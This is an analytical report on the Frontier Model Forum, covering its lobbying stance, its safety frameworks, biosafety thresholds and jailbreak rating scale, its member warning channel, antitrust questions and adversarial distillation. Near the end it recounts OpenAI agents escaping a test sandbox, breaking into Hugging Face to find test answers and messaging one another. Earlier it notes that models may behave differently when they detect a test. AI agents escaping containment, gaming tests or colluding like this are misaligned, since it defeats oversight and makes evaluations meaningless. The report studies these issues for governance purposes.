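On the day of the launch, a Fortune article by Confino (2023), *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described the Forum as potentially "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, a Harvard Kennedy School lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policy can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but to use it anyway, because the companies would always know more about their models than regulators did. He thought policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

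The Forum has a policy against lobbying, although its legal form would allow it to lobby. Its first tax return is consistent with the policy. The Forum ticked the box for organisations that spent no more than $2,000 on lobbying, all of it in-house, which includes those that spent nothing. The board of company representatives could presumably change the policy.

Whether the Forum has kept to the policy depends on what counts as lobbying. In June 2026 Meserole told a House subcommittee that he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information about AI risks, one of which the Forum runs, instead of "standing up new institutions from scratch". He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might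 have to publish information that companies share with it voluntarily.

This may all be sound advice, and it would also make things easier for the Forum's members. Meserole was lobbying by Fagan's broad definition but not by a narrower one, since he did not ask the subcommittee to support or oppose a bill, and US disclosure law does not treat testimony to a congressional committee as a lobbying contact. The narrower definition seems closer to what the Forum means by its policy, which leaves the Forum considerable room to influence what legislators consider sensible.

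The policy covers only the Forum, so each member company can still lobby for itself. Several directors have jobs in policy or public affairs, so a director can approve a Forum paper on safety practices and then cite it to legislators on their company's behalf. The arrangement also helps the Forum, because companies that disagree about legislation can still work together on safety tests.

The members' executives can also spend their own money on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that aims to discourage AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. That was more than 30 times the Forum's revenue for FY2025. As a super PAC, the fund may raise and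 spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. By October 2026, however, it had reported no new donations for a quarter, and groups that favour AI safety had become major funders too.

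## How the Forum writes shared safety practices

Specialists, many of them from the six member companies, supply the technical content of the Forum's papers. They work in groups that the Forum calls workstreams. The Frontier Model Forum lists four in its annual report:

- AI-Bio, on how models could help people to make biological weapons;
- AI-Cyber, on how models could help attackers, and defenders, of computer systems;
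- AI Security, on protecting the models themselves and the systems on which companies train and run them;
- Frontier AI Frameworks, on the companies' own policies for dangerous capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum's website now shows a fifth, AI-Nuclear.

### From a meeting to a technical report

To develop a shared practice, experts from the member companies first compare how their companies handle a problem. The Forum then consults outside experts. For biology, these include virologists and specialists in pandemic preparedness, according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page. For cybersecurity, they include people who work on cryptography and incident response.

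Once the group agrees on enough, the Forum publishes an issue brief, a short paper that is often explicitly provisional. Experts review the biology and cybersecurity papers before publication, because a paper about preventing an attack can also help someone plan one. A longer technical report may follow. Member companies can use the advice in their own frameworks, but they don't have to.

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. It usually publishes briefs on a topic first and technical reports later, and its work on frameworks is the clearest example. The Forum published a brief on the components of a framework in November 2024 and another on thresholds in February 2025, then four technical reports between April and August 2025. The series took about nine months, which is quick for a joint project by six competitors.

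The Forum's contribution to frontier AI frameworks has been to compare and explain documents that its members were already writing. Meserole overstated its part when he wrote in the annual report that it had "played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR itself, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR introduced it in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind followed that September, when the Forum was two months old and had not yet published any briefs. The Forum's first brief on frameworks came out six months after companies had promised in Seoul to write them.

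METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks. Six are the Forum's members and the other six, including xAI, Nvidia and Cohere, are not, so a company evidently can write a framework without joining the Forum.

### What a framework contains

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the core components of a framework. For example, a company that names cyberattacks as a key risk sets a capability threshold, a worrying ability such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without expert help. It then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it and could cause serious harm without further protection, the company adds safeguards. The framework also covers risk governance, or who in the company makes these decisions and who oversees them.

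The earlier technical reports cover the components one at a time, starting with the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) uses the term for procedures to find out whether a model could contribute to very severe harm, mainly by helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or advanced cyberattacks, or through some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The Forum also warned that some future abilities might make the tests unreliable. For example, a model that could recognise a test might behave differently during it.

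A risk taxonomy lists the harms that a framework covers, and the thresholds apply to those harms. The hardest question in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is what to compare a model with when judging how much danger it adds, and the Forum did not answer it. The Forum also wrote that deciding which risks are acceptable in return for which benefits "requires inclusive public discourse", which is a notable concession because each company currently makes that decision for itself.

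Mitigations are safeguards that work either on the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests, or on the system around it, for instance through user monitoring or classifiers (smaller AI programs that screen requests and answers). The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers both kinds and records their known limitations, but excludes organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. The Forum has published separate briefs on security, but none of its five technical reports is devoted to governance, so it has given the least guidance on who inside a company can stop a release.

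The last report in the 2025 series covers third-party assessment, in which people outside the company examine its models, tests or safeguards. The Forum did not include outside assessment in the list of core components it published six months later. A company can therefore have every component on the list and still decide alone whether its model has crossed a threshold.

### Biological risk as a worked case

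The AI-Bio workstream began by agreeing on terms. In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy that sorts biological safety tests by method and by subject. It describes three main methods:

- In a benchmark, a model answers a fixed set of questions, so that testers can compare models and repeat the test cheaply.
- In a red-team exercise, testers adapt their attacks to the model's answers as they go.
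- In a controlled study, one group of people attempts a task with the model and a similar group attempts it with other tools, such as a search engine.

Only the controlled study directly measures uplift, which is what the model adds to a person's abilities, while the other two measure the model alone.

The subjects range from general scientific knowledge and reasoning to hazardous knowledge and laboratory automation. The Forum divided hazardous knowledge into the steps of an attack, from the first idea to release and amplification, so that testers can see which step a model would make easier. It also noted that testers often examine a model after training but before the company adds safeguards. Such a test shows what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed.

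#### Who may see the results

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, the Forum recommended three levels of disclosure.

| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, main findings, limitations of the study |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full descriptions of a threat, detailed methods and analysis |
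| 3 | Those directly responsible for the risk, such as the developer and sometimes the government | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test questions |

These recommendations are "general rather than absolute". For eight of the scheme's 18 kinds of information, the right tier can depend on the results. For example, testers should normally name the model, but may withhold the name if the test revealed a serious weakness that someone could exploit. Information about a weakness can go to a wider audience once the company has repaired it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

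The Forum reported that some experts think testers should disclose more when they say a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, testers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible for security, but the public then learns least about the most dangerous models and has to trust the companies' account of them.

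One footnote shows how the drafting process works. A test result depends partly on how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, for instance by giving it extra training or tools. If they made little effort, a dangerous model can look safe. The Forum reported that many experts wanted testers to publish details of this effort, but there was "not sufficient consensus", so it placed them in Tier 2. It suggested that testers might still publish rough figures, such as the number of hours they spent. Outsiders therefore lack much of what they need to judge a reassuring result. There is a real security reason to withhold the details, which can help people misuse a model, but under a consensus rule those who favor withholding them prevail without having to persuade the others.

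#### The threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares four ways companies can set thresholds. A compute threshold uses the amount of computation that went into training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. This is what people ultimately care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. An outcome-based threshold is based on how much the model would help someone carry out a particular attack. Most companies chose the fourth type, the capability threshold, as a compromise.

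All six members had arrived at much the same threshold. In the Forum's wording, a model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it can significantly help people "with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats". Crossing it does not mean an attack is likely, since an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. The Forum says companies should use the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards.

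The companies' own versions, as they stood in May 2025, differ in ways that could change the answer.

| Company | Whom the model helps | Compared with | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other public research and tools | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 | Obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon |
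| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | No baseline named | Cause mass casualties |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Public research and tools now available | Carry out complex biological and chemical work |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | No baseline named | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI | A novice with basic relevant technical training | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |

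Most of these definitions use "significantly" or a similar word, and the Forum says that each developer must judge what it means. The meaning of "novice" is also unclear. OpenAI's novice has some relevant technical training and so resembles the person Microsoft calls medium-skilled, for whom Microsoft has a separate, lower threshold.

The choice of baseline may matter most. Suppose, using invented figures, that novices can complete 10% of a difficult laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 40% with today's public tools and 45% with a new model. A company that measures from 2021 would find a 35-percentage-point improvement and probably add safeguards, while one that measures from today would find only 5 points and might decide that the model changes little. Today's public tools can also include rivals' models, so a series of companies could each release a slightly more helpful model without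 any of them crossing its own threshold.

The Forum recognised this danger and said that a fixed year prevents a "shifting goalpost", but it also thought a fixed year might become too rigid as other sources of risk change. Both objections are sound. A company could report uplift against both baselines, which would take little extra work if it were already running a controlled study, but the Forum did not recommend this.

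It also did not specify how much evidence a company needs. It advised against relying on a single test and listed abilities that would be strong warning signs, such as expert-level scientific reasoning and help with acquiring materials, but it could not identify which combination of results would be conclusive. Controlled laboratory studies would help most, and by June 2025 the Forum was arranging one. The study would compare novices with AI assistance to novices with only the internet, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings and decide whether and when to release them.

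The members fully agreed only on thresholds for models that help low-skilled attackers. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also had thresholds for models that help trained scientists, and Anthropic had one for models that help state weapons programmes. The Forum left these other thresholds for later work.

Two further Forum briefs have followed. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) argues that safeguards on models need support from measures elsewhere in society. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks, and their use of specialised biology software. An agent and a tool together may have abilities that neither shows when tested alone. This is a serious problem for the 2025 threshold, because a company could test its model thoroughly, find no significant uplift, and still miss what the model can do once a user connects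 it to the right tool.

### What became of the public library

At the end of July 2026, the Forum's list of publications still did not include the public library of tests that its founders had promised. The closest thing to it is an appendix to the December 2024 taxonomy, a table of 18 public documents that describe or mention biological safety tests. Members wrote nine of them, with four from OpenAI, two each from Google DeepMind and Meta, and one from Anthropic. Some are model cards, which companies publish alongside new models and which may report that a test took place without including the questions. The table is a useful reading list, but a researcher could not use it to run most of the tests.

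The virology test that the AI Safety Fund paid for is not open to everyone. Under the Forum's reporting scheme, private test questions belong in Tier 3. In a footnote, the Forum suggested that developers might share such questions through trusted networks, such as the Forum itself. The Forum could thus become a place where members share tests privately, which would help them but not the independent researchers whom the founders also meant to help.

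Security only partly explains why the Forum has no library of tests. Tests of ordinary scientific knowledge and reasoning are much less sensitive, and outside researchers have published several. The Forum could have collected these, along with code for running and grading them. Instead, it chose to write about how companies should test their models, which is easier for rivals to agree on than a common set of tests that would rank their products.

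### Rating jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a repeatable way to bypass a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks produce only what an attacker could easily find elsewhere, while others could make a model dangerous. Developers with limited time need to know which to fix first, and they need terms for discussing the risk with governments.

The Forum's work on this was probably prompted by a dispute in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic said the episode had shown that the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published a draft in early July.

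The Forum released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared it to CVSS, the standard system security teams use to score software flaws. The Forum did not mention Anthropic's draft in its announcement, but the framework's four categories match the draft's so closely that the draft was very likely a starting point.

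| Forum's category | Anthropic's name for it | How Anthropic's draft scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | From 0, for nothing beyond existing tools, to 4, for expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | 0 if the jailbreak works on only one software flaw, more if it works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | Higher when an attacker needs less effort and skill to turn the method into an attack |
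| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Full marks if the method is public, 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted person keeps it secret |

The Forum combines the four scores into a tier. Anthropic's draft shows one way to do this. An assessor scores capability gain first and stops if it is zero. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the provisional level if they think the total understates the danger, but may not lower it. The two invented cases below follow Anthropic's rules, though the Forum may calculate its tiers differently.

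In the first case, someone posts a jailbreak on a popular website. It is easy to use and works on many programs, but it only gets the model to find old flaws that free scanning software already detects. The jailbreak would score highly for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. But its capability gain is zero, so the assessor stops there and rates it informational.

In the second, a security team spends months developing a jailbreak and reports it privately to the company. The jailbreak gets the model to find one previously unknown, critical flaw in software that millions of people use, but it does not work on anything else. The assessor gives it 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth and 0 for discoverability, so only ease of weaponization can add to the 4. The total understates what an attacker could do with the result. Anthropic's draft allows for this by listing a new critical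 flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, so the final rating depends more on the assessor's judgement than on the sum.

A jailbreak's rating also depends on timing. SecurityBrief UK cited Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used piece of software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have counted as a large gain for attackers. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner can find the flaw. Anthropic thus measures jailbreaks against current tools, although it measured biological risk against the resources of 2023. The difference is defensible because a company deciding what to repair this week needs to know what attackers gain now, while a threshold for biological weapons should not rise just because other dangerous tools have spread.

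#### Will assessors agree?

The Forum says it will continue testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. It has not published results.

Assessors can often agree by chance. If two assessors each put 80% of jailbreaks in a low tier and 20% in a high one at random, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). An agreement rate of 70% would then be barely better than chance, so the Forum should report how far its assessors' agreement exceeds chance. It should also report agreement on serious jailbreaks separately, because those matter most and an average can hide disagreement about them.

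Assessors can also agree on a wrong rating. Employees of the six companies may share assumptions about what attackers already know, and a company has some reason to rate jailbreaks of its own models leniently. A better test would include assessors from outside the industry and compare the ratings with what attackers later did. The Forum did not say in its announcement who should rate a jailbreak or how quickly a company should fix one in the highest tier.

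### Who uses the papers

Executives at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the jailbreak framework in the announcement, but none said their company would use it to rate its own jailbreaks or publish the results. Nobody from Meta praised it there, though that may not be significant. The Forum described its report on capability assessments as a view of the whole field, "not a description of any single organization's methodologies", so readers cannot tell from it which company uses which methods.

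This makes the Forum's influence hard to trace. The biosafety brief is the clearest example, because the six frameworks it cites were already in print. It recorded an agreement that companies had reached separately. The Forum's papers may have influenced later versions of the frameworks, but the Forum publishes no record of which recommendations its members have adopted. Frameworks also still vary in quality. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly because its safety framework was more established than its competitors'.

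Having members write the papers makes sense because they know more than outsiders about how their tests work in practice, and they are more likely to use advice they helped write. Companies that disagree about whether to offer their models as free downloads, as Meta and Anthropic do, probably could not have agreed quickly on anything binding. Voluntary papers let them cooperate where they agree. But a company that disagrees with a recommendation can keep it out of a paper, or ignore it if it is included.

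The table of company thresholds in the biosafety brief sets the six companies' wording side by side, so readers can see where they differ. If the Forum updated the table every year and extended it to tests and safeguards, outsiders could see which practices the companies say they follow, though not whether they follow them. As of the end of July 2026, the Forum had not updated the brief.

The papers can also influence companies through governments. The Forum has sent formal comments to US agencies on topics such as biological models, the misuse of AI and the security of AI agents. If officials adopt its advice in their own guidance, companies outside the Forum may follow it too. The advice could also have more influence now that some laws require developers to have a framework.

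## How member companies share warnings

In addition to its public papers, the Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel through which its members can warn one another of dangers in their models. All six members signed the agreement for this channel, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* of 28 March 2025. The agreement is voluntary, so no company has to send anything. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its text.

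The companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what rivals could safely tell one another. In the meantime, the Forum practised on findings that members were publishing anyway, by helping to notify researchers at the other companies about several jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's threat reports.

### How a warning travels

The agreement covers three kinds of information.

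| Category | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or normal working | Jailbreaks, or data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Suspected attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, acting autonomously |

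The categories leave out many ordinary problems with AI, such as a model giving worse financial advice to women. The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the teams working on each risk get information they can act on.

The Forum has described the procedure only in outline. Suppose a security team finds a jailbreak that gets its company's model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The warning would travel roughly like this:

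1. The company decides whether to tell the others.
2. It checks that the finding fits one of the three categories, which a jailbreak does.
3. It sends the finding through the Forum's channel, whose rules protect confidentiality and intellectual property and aim to keep the exchange within antitrust law.
4. Teams that work on the same risk at the other companies receive it.
5. They check whether the jailbreak works on their own models and fix what they find.

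The Forum has not said whether the sender can choose the recipients or stay anonymous, whether recipients must report back, or what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

Recipients may use a warning only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from 12 May 2026, lists nine: detecting threats, developing models more safely, preparing for incidents, designing tests, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and looking for weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. The list does not include using a rival's warning to set a price, plan a launch or make a model more capable.

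Of the nine, developing models more safely comes closest to ordinary product work. It lets a company generate artificial training examples from a warning to close a known safety gap. In the virus case, a recipient could write thousands of variations on the jailbreak and train its model to refuse them all, which is clearly a safety use. Warnings about capabilities are harder to confine to safety work, because engineers who learn what a rival's model can do also learn what is possible, and they will still know it even if the agreement forbids them to act on it.

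### What the members have exchanged

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts. In May it said the first year had brought "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but did not describe any of them.

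Neither these accounts nor the Frontier Model Forum's annual report includes a count that an outsider could check. The Forum has not said how many warnings the members sent, how many companies sent at least one, or how many flaws the warnings helped to fix. Its description leaves open the possibility that one of the six companies sent nearly all the warnings.

That last possibility is realistic because a company that shares a jailbreak usually admits a weakness in its own model and gains nothing directly unless the others share theirs too. The Forum itself wrote in May that sharing depends heavily on trust and loses value quickly if companies fear legal trouble or a competitive disadvantage. Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing a jailbreak would help attackers, but publishing yearly totals would not help them.

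Only members can use the channel. As of May 2026, the Forum was still planning to try voluntary sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels to governments as needed. Until sharing with outsiders begins, a warning reaches nonmembers such as xAI and Mistral only if a member tells them separately or publishes it.

### Sharing, reporting and response

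In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a company, which notifies an authority | The company's own teams, affected parties and outside specialists |
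| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight by the authority | Containing the harm and recovering |
| Basis | Voluntary | Usually a legal duty or an order | The company's own plans |

The Forum does only the first of these for its members. Two days after the brief, it showed slides with the same title at a NIST workshop, in which it stated that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". A member with a legal duty to report an incident must therefore report it directly to the authority.

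The division matters most for near misses. Suppose a model under test tries to reach the internet and a firewall stops it. Nobody is harmed, so the event may not be a reportable incident, but other developers would want to know about it. The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit such early warnings better than mandatory reports, because a rule broad enough to catch every anomaly would send the authority too many trivial notices. The argument is reasonable, but under a voluntary system the companies would know about many warning signs before any government did, and could decide whether to pass them on.

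The Forum also warned against rules that require companies to report something to a regulator because they shared it with each other. Companies would then share less. The simplest way to avoid this is to base the duty to report on the event alone. A company would have to report a serious incident whether or not it had told its rivals, so withholding a warning from them would not exempt it from reporting. The Forum did not spell out such a rule.

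Some of its other advice would give companies more influence over what they must disclose. It recommended that companies that must report incidents help define them, and that deadlines leave time for thorough analysis. Companies know which definitions their engineers could apply consistently, but they also benefit from narrow definitions and long deadlines. An authority may need a rough early notice more than a complete one. A short first report followed by a fuller one would give the authority early notice and leave companies time for analysis.

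### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law limits how far rivals can cooperate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to an analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, courts usually apply one of two standards. Nakedly anticompetitive agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, are illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

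Exchanges of security information usually pass the rule of reason. Companies learn little about a rival's prices or launch plans from a jailbreak warning, each recipient still decides alone how to respond, and customers get safer products. In a 2014 policy statement, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

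The antitrust risk grows when a safety warning includes commercial information. A company could warn its rivals that models of a certain kind can now find unknown software flaws without help. If it added that its own model would launch in June at a certain price, they could use that information to compete less hard. If the companies then agreed on a launch date, they would be limiting competition directly. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, noted the antitrust agencies' continued focus on competitively sensitive information in the first quarter of 2026.

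This uncertainty may already have limited joint safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released to the public. In a comment to the two agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, cited a suggestion in Lawfare that antitrust concerns may hold back joint work on unreleased systems. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from rivals, so it is hard to tell how much of their caution comes from antitrust concerns.

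#### Why a joint pause is the hard case

Any company is free to slow down on its own. OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and reward, after a security incident in the summer of 2026. The antitrust problem starts when rivals agree to stop together. A writer for Lawfare called the coordinated pause the sharpest form of that problem and quoted one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. That condition makes sense for safety, since a company that stops alone may do nothing but lose its lead, but it also makes each company's restraint depend on its rivals', which is what antitrust law targets.

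Unlike a security warning, a pause works by reducing competition. Its supporters would have to argue that racing is dangerous, and the Supreme Court has been unreceptive to that kind of argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful.

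A narrower agreement might stand a better chance. If the companies agreed not to release a model until it had passed a common biosafety test, the arrangement would resemble a product standard, and each company could still develop as fast as it liked. But the agreement would have the same effect as a pause if no current model could pass the test.

Private plaintiffs can also sue without waiting for the agencies. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The claim concerns a slowdown, not the exchange of security warnings, but such a case can make company lawyers more cautious about any meeting between rivals.

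### Requests for guidance and exemption in 2026

Companies had lost their main official guide to collaborating with competitors before the Forum's agreement began. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, recounts how the Biden administration withdrew the two agencies' 2000 guidelines on the subject at the very end of its term. The agencies said the guidelines were no longer reliable but did not replace them.

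On 23 February 2026 the Department of Justice and the FTC asked the public whether they should issue new guidance, and later extended the deadline for comments to 21 May. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for guidance on AI safety and security. Meserole made a similar request to Congress two weeks after the deadline.

In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill that would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing threat information, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill before further negotiations.

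In September Amodei asked for much broader antitrust permission, which would let rivals coordinate a slower pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded within days that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson did not name Anthropic, stressed that this was his personal opinion, and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

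These are the closest things to an official answer, but they concern the slowdown and do not settle whether the Forum's members may share warnings about unreleased models. The two requests are easy to confuse, and companies that ask for permission to slow down together may make officials more suspicious of the more modest request to share warnings. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the push for an exemption a ruse, but they also proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

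Most antitrust specialists seem to think the companies can manage without an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collected experts' views on coordinated slowdowns. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and many thought guidance would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argued that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

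Several of the Chamber's experts recommended seeking a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan the company has described. The FTC's advisory opinions work similarly. The Forum's agreement would suit this process well because it already has a written scope and a list of permitted uses. A favourable letter would reassure the members' lawyers and might make more details of the channel public. The Forum has not announced that it has asked for one.

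### Sharing information about distillation

The companies have been most open about using the channel against unauthorised distillation of their models, which the Forum calls adversarial distillation. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information through the Forum about Chinese efforts to copy their models. They planned to detect such efforts together and report on them publicly, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank.

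The Forum had already published an issue brief in February explaining the main distillation methods. A distiller can ask a model to write out its reasoning on thousands of hard problems and train another model on the answers. If the company hides its model's reasoning, the distiller can submit its own reasoning for the model to correct, or have the model grade answers and explain the grades. Teachers and researchers do the same things for legitimate reasons, so one company may struggle to recognise an attack from its own records. A distiller can also spread requests over several companies' models, and sharing information could reveal a pattern that no single company would see.

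This sharing raises its own antitrust question. Members can tell one another which accounts look suspicious and let each decide whether to block them. If they agreed to block the same customer, this would start to look like a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. Meserole told Congress in a footnote that clearer guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

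The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats the problem purely as one of safety and security. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. A copied model might keep the original's skill at programming but not its training to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. Meserole added that once someone releases such a copy for free download, any attacker can use it without a company watching. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds a military concern, since Chinese companies are trying to copy models that could have military uses.

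The companies also have a lot of money at stake, which the Forum's brief does not mention. *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (Roya News, 2026) reports that US officials estimated the lost profits at billions of dollars a year. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in April that people largely accept distillation by researchers unless the researchers want to build a commercial competitor (Toner (2026)). This implies that people object to distillation because of the competition.

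Two hypothetical cases help separate the safety motive from the commercial one. If a foreign company distilled an American model and gave the copy excellent safeguards, most of the danger of misuse would disappear, but the American company would lose just as many customers. If a developer built a powerful model without copying anyone and released it for free download, attackers could still strip out its safeguards. The safety argument is sound, but it applies to more than distillation, and the members have chosen to act together on distillation, which also threatens their revenue.

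The agreement allows only safety and security uses, so warnings about distillation fit it best when the copied skill is dangerous, such as finding software flaws. The Forum's brief also covers copying of mathematical ability, image analysis and general reasoning, where the link to public safety is weaker. Sharing these warnings probably protects both safety and profits, and the balance depends on the model and who is copying it.

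### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had carried it out.

Neither OpenAI nor the Forum has publicly described any role the Forum played. In its first disclosure and later updates, OpenAI (2026) named the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, as the outside groups helping it investigate the break-in. OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), names the same three. As of 10 September, the Forum had not listed a statement on the break-in among its publications.

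OpenAI may still have warned the other members through the Forum's confidential channel without saying so publicly. It had good reason to, because its agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial program that manages software packages and that other developers may also use in their test environments. The agents had also left one another messages there, although they were supposed to work separately. Both facts would fit the agreement's categories. OpenAI did tell the program's maker about the flaws.

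Outsiders had to ask for details in public. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that Toner said OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the event. The detailed account came a month later. Members might have received it sooner through the channel, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether they did.

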